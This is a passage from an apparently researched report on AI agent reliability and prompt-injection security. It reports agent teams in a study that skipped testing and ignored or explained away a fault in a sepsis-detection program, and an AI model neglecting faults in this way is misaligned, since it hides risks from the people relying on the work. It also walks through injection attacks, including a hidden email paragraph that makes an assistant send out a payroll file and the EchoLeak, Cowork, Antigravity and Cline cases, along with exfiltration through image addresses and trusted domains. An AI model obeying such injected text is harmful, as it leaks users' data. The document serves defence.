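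This finding weakens the case for recovery. It does not make the original multiplication any worse, since further mistakes make no difference if one is enough to spoil a run. But an agent that notices and corrects an error may still be a little less reliable for the rest of the run, because the record of the error remains in its context. Parcha's scratchpad had a more direct version of the same problem. Developers can reduce it by deleting failed attempts from the context or starting a fresh context for each part of the job. The effect is probably smaller in current agents, because the 2025 result predates most of the models now in use, nearly all of which reason before they act.

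Another difficulty is that p itself may depend on the length of the task. Zhao gave two openly available reasoning models a task whose steps a program could check, then asked for twice as many steps and compared accuracy on the steps that both versions shared. In all four experiments, the models did worse on those early steps in the longer version. Most of the effect seems to come from the material in the prompt. The largest single cause for both models was the longer lists they had to look things up in.

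So a developer who measures p on short tests and raises it to the power n may overestimate the chance of success on a long task. The experiments used synthetic problems and only two models, and they don't show how large the effect would be in a coding agent. For now, nobody can tell from METR's data whether an agent becomes more or less reliable during a task. The results on four runs in a row seem to imply that the risk of failure rises, the opposite of what Ord now believes. But that inference holds only if the first steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one, which wasn't true of Zhao's problems.

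### A million steps without a mistake

If steps fail at random, an old remedy is to do each one several times and take a vote. Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, tried this on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). The researchers split the puzzle into single moves, asked a model for each move repeatedly, and accepted a move once it had enough votes. The system made every move correctly.

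Some arithmetic shows why voting is so powerful. Suppose the first move to get three votes wins, and each vote is wrong with a small probability q. In the worst case, all the wrong votes go to the same wrong move. It then wins with a probability of about

10 × q³

If the model is right 99.9% of the time, q is 0.001, and the vote goes wrong about once in 100 million moves. The model would then solve the whole puzzle about 99% of the time. Without voting, it would probably make a mistake within its first 700 moves. Voting is enough only when each move is already fairly reliable. A model that is right only 99% of the time would fail even with three votes, because the vote would go wrong about ten times in a million moves.

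Voting also needs the errors to be independent. If a model always misreads a certain arrangement of disks, all its votes will agree on the wrong move. A few of the million moves took noticeably more rounds of voting than the rest, which Meyerson and colleagues admit could be concerning. But the errors varied enough for the right move to win every time.

The experiment proves that a task that takes a million model calls in sequence can succeed, but not that an agent could do a million steps of office work. Each move in the puzzle has one correct answer, every call looks much like the last, and the designers knew in advance how to divide the work. In those respects the system is closer to a workflow than to an agent, and its success supports Parcha's advice to split a job into small, testable steps. An agent looking for the cause of failed purchases can't easily choose its next step by vote,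 because several steps may be reasonable. It can still use voting for narrower questions, such as whether a line of code rounds a price correctly.

### Teams of agents that check less

Adding more agents is another way to catch errors, since one may notice what another missed, but Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that it can have the opposite effect. They compared a single coding agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders, all running the same model. The manager split the work into eight modules, one for each coder. They ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models.

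In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked for a program that would catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both on the test data, so the agents had to choose a balance. The teams' programs caught fewer cases than the single agent's did:

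| Model | Sepsis cases caught, team compared with single agent |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 59 percentage points lower |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36 points lower |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 points lower |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | about 5 points lower |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | about 1 point lower |

The two goals conflicted, so missing more cases also meant spending less, and the gap does not only reflect mistakes. The transcripts are better evidence of errors. With Mythos Preview, teams were less likely than a single agent to test the finished program on real data, less likely to discover that it was missing patients, and less likely to try to fix the problem once they had. Coders kept to their own modules and ignored the fault, explained it away or left it to somebody else. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders fail to help in an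 emergency.

On average across the five models, the single agent's program caught 24 percentage points more cases than the team's. Among runs with the same record of testing, discovering and attempting a fix, the difference shrank to four points. Another Claude model labelled these behaviours. It had to quote evidence for every label, but it knew how each run had ended, which may have influenced how it read some transcripts.

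The results were less clear on a second task, recommending news articles without promoting misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points, while the other models' teams scored 12 to 17 points lower than single agents. The three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. A developer therefore can't predict how well a new team will do from an agent's performance when working alone or a team's performance on another task.

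In the correction formula, the teams had nine agents and a lower c. Review did not reliably restore c, whether the coders reviewed one another, the manager reviewed everyone or each coder had a dedicated reviewer. Telling reviewers to look for safety problems in the whole system made no consistent difference. A group chat helped somewhat with the stronger models. The most reliable remedy was to make one coder responsible for the safety of the finished product, with permission to change any file, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing the work. Even so, Opus 4.6 teams remained eight points behind the single agent on the news task.

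Anthropic's research system had done much better with a team of agents than with a single agent, but its subagents were collecting separate facts, so a missing fact in one report did not break the others. The eight modules of a program, however, have to work together. Someone has to run the whole program, and often no agent in these teams was responsible for doing so. All the models came from one developer, so other companies' agents might behave differently.

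### Which tasks the multiplication fits

For a rough estimate, a developer can count the errors that nobody will catch. A run of n steps contains about

n × (1 − p) × (1 − c)

of them. Twenty steps at 95%, with a check that catches 90% of errors, leave 0.1 uncaught errors per run, which is why about 90% of such runs succeed. With no check, c is zero, the same run contains one error on average, and the original multiplication applies.

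Multiplying the success rates of individual steps works best for long sequences in which every step has to be right, errors are random and the results don't reveal them. For example, if an agent copies 200 figures from scanned invoices into each spreadsheet with 99.5% accuracy per figure, only 37% of its spreadsheets would be free of errors, and a wrong amount would look much like a right one. If the invoices also print their totals, a line of code can compare them with the sum of the copied amounts and catch most of the errors. The multiplication also applies to steps that nobody can undo, such as payments and emails, unless they are checked first.

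Multiplying the success rates of the steps gives too pessimistic an estimate for programming with good tests, where the agent learns about many of its errors soon after making them. It is also the wrong calculation for a batch of separate items. METR would count a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. An agent that has a 95% chance of solving each one will produce about 950 good answers, even though it has almost no chance of getting all thousand right.

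Many failures have little to do with the number of steps. GPT-5 misfiled the refund ticket because of one inference, and splitting the work into smaller steps or repeating it might not have helped. The same is true of work that depends on judgement throughout. In its November update, METR asked models to design tests of AI systems that its own staff could use. Faisal reports that the staff considered none of the designs good enough, although Claude Opus 5.5 came close. No program can check such a design, so an agent may finish every step without an error message and still produce a design nobody wants.

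Errors compound in a workflow too, since each of its model calls can fail, but it usually makes fewer calls. Google's refund agent made six model calls for a successful refund, while the workflow had two stages that relied on a model. If every call or stage were 95% reliable, the agent would succeed 74% of the time and the workflow 90%. Better models narrow that gap, and at 99.9% reliability the figures would be 99.4% and 99.8%. For a short, routine job, a developer choosing between the two designs would then have more important things to consider than that difference, such as what the agent could do with its five tools if a customer's message misled it.

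## How outside text can take control of an agent

A customer who wants an undeserved refund from Google's refund agent might write part of the complaint as an instruction, hoping the model will follow it. This kind of prompt injection exploits how a language model processes text, so it requires no password or ordinary software bug.

### Instructions and data in one sequence

Before each model call, the surrounding program joins the developer's instructions (s), the user's request (u) and any outside data (d) into one sequence of tokens. The model then calculates how likely each possible next token is, given the whole sequence:

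P(next token | s, u, d)

The program inserts markers to show where each part of the input begins, and developers train their models to give more weight to instructions from the developer and the user than to anything in a tool result. But the markers are tokens too, and the training only makes the model less likely to obey outside text. No rule prevents the words of an email from influencing the next tool call. Developers can't simply stop outside text from influencing the output, because a model that ignored an email couldn't summarise it.

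Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection. An attacker would type a database command into the name field of a web form, and the database would run it. Programmers learned to prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so the database stores whatever is in the name field as a name. This fix isn't available for a language model because it has no separate channel for data.

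Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named prompt injection after SQL injection. Riley Goodside had just published examples in which he asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to translate a passage into French. The passage contained instructions to disregard the request and print a taunt, and GPT-3 printed the taunt. Goodside then added a warning that the passage might contain trick directions, but GPT-3 still followed the passage's instructions. Four days after naming the attack, Willison (2022) wrote in *I don’t know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection and many other exploits but had "no idea how to reliably beat" this one.

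In 2022, injected instructions usually produced a silly answer, and the attacker often had to type them into the application. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake and colleagues (2023) studied applications that fetch text themselves, where an attacker only has to leave instructions somewhere the model will later read them. In one test, they placed a short instruction in the middle of a full Wikipedia article. It directed a GPT-4 search application to look up a code word, and the search result contained the main instructions. In another, they wrote the instructions in Base64, which encodes text as seemingly meaningless characters, and the model decoded and followed them. A filter that searched for suspicious phrases would have found little in the article or the encoded string.

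### An email that sends out a file

Suppose Nadia, who runs a small company, has an assistant with tools to read her inbox, search her files and send email. She asks it to summarise the morning's messages and answer the simple ones.

1. The model calls the inbox tool, and the program returns six emails. One comes from a stranger posing as a supplier. Below a question about a delivery is a paragraph in white type on a white background, which Nadia wouldn't see. It claims that an auditor needs the latest payroll file and gives an outside address.
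2. The program adds all six emails to the context. The hidden paragraph is now in the same sequence of tokens as Nadia's request.
3. The model treats the paragraph as part of its job and searches for the payroll file. The program runs the search because Nadia has let the assistant search her files.
4. The model writes an email to the outside address and attaches the file. The program sends it because Nadia has let the assistant answer messages.
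5. The model writes its summary, which may not mention the payroll file at all.

Nadia had allowed the assistant to use each of these tools, so neither the search nor the email would look unusual in the log. A good current model would probably refuse at step 3, but if it didn't, nothing else in this design would stop it from sending the file.

A workflow could summarise the same messages more safely. Code would fetch each email, send it to a model for a two-sentence summary and put the result on a page. The hidden paragraph could still corrupt the summary, for example by making the model report that the supplier has a new bank account, and Nadia might then pay a thief. But the model couldn't search her files or send an email, because the program would fetch the next message whatever the model wrote.

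The workflow is only this safe if the program treats the summary as plain text. Suppose the page also displays pictures, and the hidden paragraph makes the model include a picture's web address in the summary. Nadia's browser would automatically request the picture from the attacker's server, and the address could contain words copied from her messages. An attacker could steal much more this way if one model call reads the whole inbox than if each call reads a single email, even though the model never chooses an action.

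### Willison's three conditions for data theft

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent:

- **Access to private data**, such as Nadia's payroll file.
- **Exposure to untrusted content**, such as an email from a stranger.
- **A way to communicate externally** that could carry the data out.

Removing any one of them would prevent this kind of theft, but it would usually make the agent much less useful. Nadia could stop her assistant from reading strangers' emails, but then it would miss messages from most new customers. Without access to her files, it couldn't tell a customer whether an order had shipped. Without the email tool, it could only draft replies, and Nadia would have to read and send each one.

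Other business agents have the same problem. Bowley's *Does the “lethal trifecta” kill the idea of fully autonomous AI Agents* lists customer records, invoices, staff files and source code among the private data that companies want agents to use. The untrusted content includes supplier documents and open-source code, which agents often need for the same tasks. Error logs, like those read by the agent that investigated the shop's failed purchases, seem internal but often contain text that customers typed into a form.

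A research agent that reads only public web pages meets two of the three conditions and has nothing confidential to leak. Access to a company's own reports would make it more useful to the company, but it would then meet all three conditions.

The third condition is the easiest to overlook. An agent can send data out without an email tool, because opening a web page sends the page's address to a server, and the address can contain data. An agent given web access to read documentation may therefore also be able to leak passwords.

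Willison's conditions apply only to data theft. An agent that cannot send data out could still follow an injected instruction to delete files, and Google's refund agent could pay the wrong person without revealing anything confidential.

### Attacks on real products

In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software. Copilot answers questions by retrieving relevant emails and documents. The researchers got an email past Microsoft's prompt injection filter by wording it as advice to its human recipient. When the recipient later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. The email's instructions then led Copilot to include an image address containing confidential text in its answer.

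The browser requested the image without a click from the user. Microsoft blocked images from addresses that weren't on an approved list, but the researchers sent the request through a Microsoft service that was. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, fixed it on its own servers and reported no affected customers. EchoLeak is relevant to the case for workflows because the attack didn't require Copilot to choose a harmful action. Copilot retrieved text and wrote an answer, and the browser sent the data out.

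Like Aim Security, the security company PromptArmor found a way to get data out through an address that the developer had trusted. It found this weakness in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, in January 2026. Cowork blocked most outgoing connections but allowed those to Anthropic's own servers. A document with hidden instructions led the agent to upload a user's files to those servers, into an Anthropic account that the attacker controlled.

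PromptArmor had also attacked Antigravity, Google's programming tool, as Willison recounted in 2025. It hid instructions in one-pixel type on a web page that posed as a guide to connecting two pieces of software. Gemini, the model in Antigravity, read the page, collected passwords and code from the user's workspace, and used a browser subagent to send them to a malicious site. Asking an agent to follow an online guide is an ordinary request, and this one met all three of Willison's conditions.

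Security researchers staged all of these attacks, but in February 2026 a real attacker used the method against Cline, a coding agent. Cline's developers had given Claude access to a shell and used it to sort bug reports, which anyone could file on the project's public page. The researcher Adnan Khan showed that instructions in the title of a report could make the model run an outsider's code, and that an attacker could then steal the keys for publishing Cline. About a week after he published his findings, somebody used a stolen key to release an altered version of Cline. Developers downloaded it roughly 4,000 times in the approximately eight hours it was available.

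The altered version installed OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, on their computers. Peter Steinberger had released it under another name in November 2025, and it spread quickly in late January 2026. OpenClaw runs on the user's own machine and takes requests through chat apps such as WhatsApp. Many users let it read their email, open their files and run shell commands, so it met all three conditions.

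A flaw in OpenClaw allowed a malicious web page to steal the key that controls a user's agent, until a new version fixed it at the end of January. Koi Security then checked 2,857 skills (instruction files that teach the agent particular jobs) on the project's public exchange and found 341 malicious ones. Most of these tried to get users to install software that steals passwords. In February the project began scanning skills for malware. The agent that deleted a safety researcher's messages was also OpenClaw, but no attacker was involved.

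Much of this was ordinary insecure software and malware rather than prompt injection. But skills make the underlying weakness worse. The model is meant to treat a stranger's email as data, but it is meant to follow a skill even when a stranger wrote it. A user who installs a skill without reading it lets an unknown author direct the agent, which other attackers can do only by deception.

These cases can't show how often such attacks happen. Researchers look for flaws in well-known products and publish what they find, while companies may never notice a successful theft. Prompt injection played only a small part in the reports of misused files that Zhong and colleagues collected, but those reports contain little about stolen data.

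### How often attacks succeed

Contests and laboratory tests give better numbers, as long as each success rate is reported with the number of attempts. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a public competition run by Gray Swan, a security company. Researchers from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and the British and American governments' AI institutes co-wrote the paper. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user. About 3% of attempts succeeded, ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and no model resisted every attack.

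Gray Swan and its partners later built a benchmark from a further 28 scenarios, in which an attack might steal data, destroy it or move money. They kept 1,130 attacks that worked well across several models. Anthropic published these results in its system card (a report on a model's tests) for Claude Opus 5:

| Model | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
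| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

Anthropic has an obvious interest in this comparison, but it tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may include some. Small differences in the test can't explain the tenfold gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so a company's exposure depends a good deal on which model it uses.

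Anthropic warns that a fixed list of known attacks can give a false sense of security, so it also tests its models against attackers that adapt. In the coding and computer-use tests, the attacker was itself an AI system, trained to find weaknesses. In the browser test, professional testers wrote the attacks. Opus 5, with reasoning turned on, had these results:

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success | The same, with safeguards |
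|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browsing the web | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

In coding, only 0.56% of attack attempts succeeded, but attackers with 200 attempts each got through in a third of the scenarios. The second figure is more useful to a developer with one agent to protect, though it assumes that attackers can practise on the exact scenario and try again unnoticed. Real attackers seldom know how a company has set up its agent, and repeated failures may give them away.

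Attack success rates have fallen quickly. VentureBeat reported that in February 2026, a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 working through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. The rates for Opus 5 are a small fraction of these, though the tests were not identical.

But progress has been uneven. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test, while the newer Opus 4.8 was fooled in 7% of the coding attempts reported alongside Opus 5. Either the attacker had improved or the model had become easier to fool, and the published rates don't show which. More capable models aren't always safer. Without safeguards, browser attacks worked 29.7% of the time on Claude Mythos 5 but 0.93% of the time on the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.

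The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* based its headline on the zero in the table, but also noted that OpenAI had admitted in December that the problem might never be fully solved. No attacks succeeded in the 129 scenarios, which is an excellent result. But even if those scenarios were a random sample of what attackers will try, the true success rate could be as high as 2.3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), and attackers don't choose at random. The result also depends on safeguards outside the model. Without them, attacks succeeded in 11 of the scenarios.

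### What repeated attempts add

An attacker who can keep trying needs to succeed only once. If each attempt works with probability r, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts works is

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − r)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37. The same arithmetic makes long tasks fail, but here the developer has to stop every attempt. Reducing the success rate to 0.1% lowers the chance over 100 attempts to about 10%, but over 1,000 attempts it is 63% again.

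Independence is a strong assumption here too. The Gray Swan results show how far the formula is from measured rates:

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. They are much higher than the 0.5% from the public competition because this test used attacks Gray Swan considered very strong, whereas the competition counted every attack participants tried. The 63% after 100 attempts matches the 1% example only by coincidence.

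Every measured rate is lower than the prediction, mainly because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. When Opus 5 operated a computer through its screen, about 15 of the 2,800 attacks succeeded, an average of 0.54%, but all of them were in one scenario. The attacker succeeded about once in 13 attempts in that scenario and failed in all 200 attempts in each of the other 13 scenarios.

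So repeated attempts help an attacker less than the formula suggests when the model handles the task well, and much more than the average suggests when it handles the task badly. Developers can't tell from a system card which kind of task their own agent has. Attackers can also spread their attempts over many companies. If one email goes to 10,000 assistants and works on 0.2% of them, the attacker gets data from 20. Assistants that run the same model would probably respond alike, so the real number might be close to zero or very large.

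### Newer models and pasted text

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt injection evaluation in the card. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that the model tied with Claude Fable 5.1 for the lowest attack success rate on the Gray Swan benchmark.

Anthropic's cheaper Haiku 5.5 followed in October. It roughly matched the company's strongest models against adaptive attackers, but it did worse than Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, according to *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026). Most of the remaining weakness was in operating a computer through its screen. Teams that use Haiku 5.5 as a subagent for Opus 5.5 to save money should check which model reads the untrusted content.

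Although Opus 5.5 resists hostile web pages better than earlier models, it is more likely to follow malicious instructions in text that users paste into their own messages. Digital Matters looked for a figure for this increase and found none. When a tool fetches an email, the program labels it as a tool result, which gives the model a clue that the words come from someone else. If Nadia copies the same email into the chat and asks for a summary, it arrives as part of her request, and the model can tell who wrote it only from the wording. A developer who upgraded for the better resistance to web pages would also have acquired this weakness, so it makes sense to test an agent again whenever the model changes, using the kinds of text that its own users give it.

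## Can an agent be protected without narrowing what it does?

The ideal defence would make Nadia's assistant ignore the hidden paragraph about the payroll file while leaving it all its tools and the freedom to choose its own steps. Developers have attempted this by training models to disregard instructions in outside text, and by filtering that text before the model reads it.

### Training and filters

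OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company trains the agent in its Atlas web browser. An AI attacker searches for injections that work, and OpenAI then trains the agent to resist them. In one attack it found, an email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had only asked for an out-of-office reply. Training like this probably explains much of the recent fall in attack rates, but nobody knows how well it works against undiscovered attacks.

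Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, objects to relying on defences that only work most of the time. He argues that "in application security 99% is a failing grade", because an attacker will look for the remaining 1%. That standard suits an assistant that could send out a payroll file, but it is too strict for an agent that only reads public web pages, because an occasional successful attack there does much less harm.

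A filter is a separate program, often a small language model, that removes or flags incoming text resembling an injected instruction. Filters and training have both done badly against attackers who adapt. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for the majority.

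Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested ten defences against both a fixed attack and attacks that adapted to the defence. These are their results for three filters protecting GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper OpenAI model:

| Filter | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attacks succeed |
|---|---|---|
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% |

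The adaptive attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defence, so the filters stopped some of them. But PIGuard would have looked perfect to a developer who tested it only against the fixed attack.

Filters also limit what an agent can do. PIGuard and ProtectAI cut the agents' success on ordinary tasks by a quarter to a half on every model, because they also removed harmless text that the agents needed. Using a better model may be more worthwhile than adding a filter. The fixed attack worked only 0.3% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5 without any defence, so there were very few successful attacks for a filter to prevent.

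### Designs that assume the model can be fooled

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) assumes that some attacks will fool the model. Its principle is that once a model has read untrusted content, that content must have no way to trigger a harmful action. The paper describes six designs that follow this principle to different degrees, and all of them restrict the agent in some way.

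In the simplest design, the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results. A shop's chatbot might send a customer a link to their last order or direct them to the page for changing a password. Because the model never reads the shop's records, text in them can't mislead it. However, the developer has to prepare every action in advance, and an assistant for finding files would lose most of its ability to search by meaning.

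A more flexible design has the model write its plan before it reads any untrusted content. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, it plans to read the calendar and then email the boss. A malicious calendar entry can change the text of that email, but it can't add another recipient. However, the agent can't change course either, so one that answers questions from a database couldn't decide after seeing one query's result that it needs another. A loose plan also protects poorly, since an agent allowed to search for and move files could still move a confidential file to a public drive.

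Another design, which Willison proposed in 2023, uses two models. A privileged model plans and calls the tools but never reads outside text. That text goes to a quarantined model, which has no tools. The program stores the quarantined model's answers under labels, so the privileged model can have the program display "summary 1" without reading the summary itself. In a simpler version for sorting documents, a separate model reads each file and can answer only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can cause that model to label it an invoice, but it can't affect how the other files are sorted.

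Nadia had asked her assistant to summarise the morning's messages and answer the simple ones. These designs would change that job as follows:

| Design | What the assistant could still do | What a hidden paragraph could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of actions | Open the inbox for Nadia to read | Nothing |
| Plan before reading | Summarise the messages and send the replies in its plan | Change what the summary and replies contain |
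| One isolated model per message | Sort messages into set categories | Put its own message in the wrong category |
| Privileged and quarantined models | Summarise, and draft replies that the planning model never sees | Falsify the summary, or supply a wrong address |

Another design protects against attacks in the user's own message. The program turns a customer's request for a car quote into a database query, then deletes the request from the context before the model writes the answer, so nothing in the request can make the model offer a discount. This could help against attacks in pasted text, to which Claude Opus 5.5 is more vulnerable than its predecessor. However, the answer can't respond to anything else the customer wrote.

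Coding agents lose the most capability. In the safest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues considered for a coding agent, the agent sees outside documentation only as a list of functions in a strict format, which might limit names to 30 characters. It never sees the explanations and examples that a programmer would rely on. Under the same restriction, the agent investigating the shop's failed purchases might manage with an error code and a file name, but it couldn't read a customer's own account of what went wrong.

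In June 2025, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubted that general-purpose agents could offer reliable guarantees while the agents and their defences depended on current language models. They recommended building agents for particular applications instead. Attack rates have fallen a great deal since then, but lower rates do not provide the guarantees they doubted were possible.

### Meta's Rule of Two

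Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) restricts what the agent can reach and lets it choose the order of its steps. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- It processes untrusted content.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not run autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer has to find another reliable check.

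Meta's rule builds on Willison's three conditions for data theft, but its last property also covers actions such as payments and deletions. Google's refund agent has all three properties because it reads the complaint, looks up the customer's purchases and pays out money, so under the rule a person would have to confirm the refund.

Meta gives an example for each pair of properties. A travel assistant reads the web and has access to the user's private details, so a person confirms every booking. A research agent can browse any website and fill in forms, but its browser runs in a sandbox and isn't logged in to anything. A company's coding agent changes live systems with little human involvement, but it reads only material from authors the company trusts. An agent can also switch from one pair to another during a session, for example by searching the web first and then losing its ability to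 communicate before it opens internal files.

The research and coding agents keep most of their autonomy, so the rule is less restrictive for them than a fixed plan. It is harder to apply to Nadia's assistant, which could either read only messages from people she knows or draft replies for her to approve. Meta acknowledges that users may approve actions without checking them, as most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment seem to have done, and that the rule suits background agents poorly because they have to stop work to ask a person. The rule also doesn't prevent every kind of harm, since an assistant that can't send anything could still give Nadia a summary containing a thief's bank details.

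### How CaMeL checks where data came from

An attacker can still redirect messages in Willison's two-model design. If Nadia asks the assistant to find Bob's address in her latest email and send him a reminder, the quarantined model has to read the email, and a paragraph hidden there could make it return an attacker's address. The privileged model would then send the reminder there without seeing the address.

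Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, closed this gap in 2025 with CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"). As Willison explains, CaMeL turns the request into a short program, roughly like this one:

```
email = latest_email()
address = reader("Find Bob's address", email)
send_email(to=address, text="We meet tomorrow")
```

The request then goes through five stages:

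1. The privileged model sees Nadia's request and a description of the tools, but no emails. It writes the program.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs the program line by line, fetches the email. It tags the email with its source and with who may read it.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns Bob's address. It has no tools, and its answer must have the form of an email address.
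4. The interpreter tags the address as untrusted, because it came from an email that somebody else wrote.
5. Before the interpreter sends anything, it checks the rule for the email tool. If the address is one that Nadia trusts, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the program asks her.

The hidden paragraph can still corrupt the address in stage 3, but the rule catches it in stage 5. The paragraph can't start a search for the payroll file because the program has no line that searches for files.

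Somebody has to write those rules and keep them up to date. Willison, who has worked in application security for two decades, said that asking ordinary users to think about security policies made him "deeply nervous". If the rules are too strict, the program will keep asking Nadia for approval, and she may start approving everything. Debenedetti and colleagues also wrote that prompt injection was "not fully solved".

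### What CaMeL costs in finished tasks

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) tested CaMeL on 112 tasks involving industrial equipment, such as working out which sensors would reveal an overheating compressor. A lead agent delegated the work to four specialist agents, and each agent ran CaMeL. Across five models, CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average drop was 13.4 points.

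Most of the failures happened because the model had to commit to a plan before it saw any data. Sometimes a tool's result showed that another action was needed, but the program could no longer add one. In other cases, a specialist that couldn't find data for the right machine or dates returned data for something similar, and the lead agent's program continued without detecting the substitution. An ordinary agent might have caught it when reading the result. So planning first can make an agent less reliable as well as less flexible, because it removes some of the checks that stop errors from building up.

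Full protection causes larger losses than these. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any rules on tool calls, so an attacker couldn't add steps but could still corrupt the data in them. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that switching on CaMeL's rules halved its success rate on a set of banking tasks.

Without strict rules, CaMeL still lets many attacks through. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested attacks that plant false data instead of instructions. The attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time with no defence and 23.1% against CaMeL with its normal rules. A stricter setting, which also tracks how data influences the program's choices, stopped all of them. But complete rules are much harder to write for a real company than for a test.

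*ToolFence* (2026) found that CaMeL was also significantly slower than simple filters, because one task may involve several attempts at writing the program and extra calls to the quarantined model.

CaMeL's benefit is hard to show on the best models. In a second test, Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 attacked tasks on each model. Without CaMeL, the attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time on GPT-4.1 but only 1.5% of the time on Fable 5, and never on GPT-5.5. They warn that GPT-5.5's result may reflect the attacks chosen for the test more than the model's resistance. A developer who puts CaMeL around such a model gets protection against attacks that nobody has tried yet, but the agent finishes measurably fewer tasks. That may be worthwhile for a bank, but it would not be for an agent that drafts meeting notes.

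### Successors to CaMeL

CaMeL protects one agent at a time, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found that a team of agents can still be vulnerable even when each one follows CaMeL's design correctly. They asked such a team to send Julie a Slack message summarizing some job applications. One agent fetched the applications from a database, which also contained an injected instruction. The lead agent put the summary into its request to a third agent, which sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as trusted and also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

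The extension multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data between agents separately. In the test with 949 attacked tasks, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average without protection, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. On the industrial tasks, multi-CaMeL lowered task success by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) checks the whole plan before any tool runs. Suppose a security team requires approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL would detect a missing approval only when the program tried to disconnect the computer, perhaps after a long and expensive investigation. CaMeLoT finds the missing step beforehand and has the model repair the plan. It may also reject some safe plans, because it simplifies loops to check them.

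Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's data tracking can fail in subtle ways. A program can reveal a secret through a line of code that doesn't run. For example, it might mark a customer as rich, remove the mark only if the balance is low, and then send an email if the mark remains. When the balance is high, the line that removes the mark never runs, so CaMeL doesn't record that the mark depends on the balance, and it allows the email.

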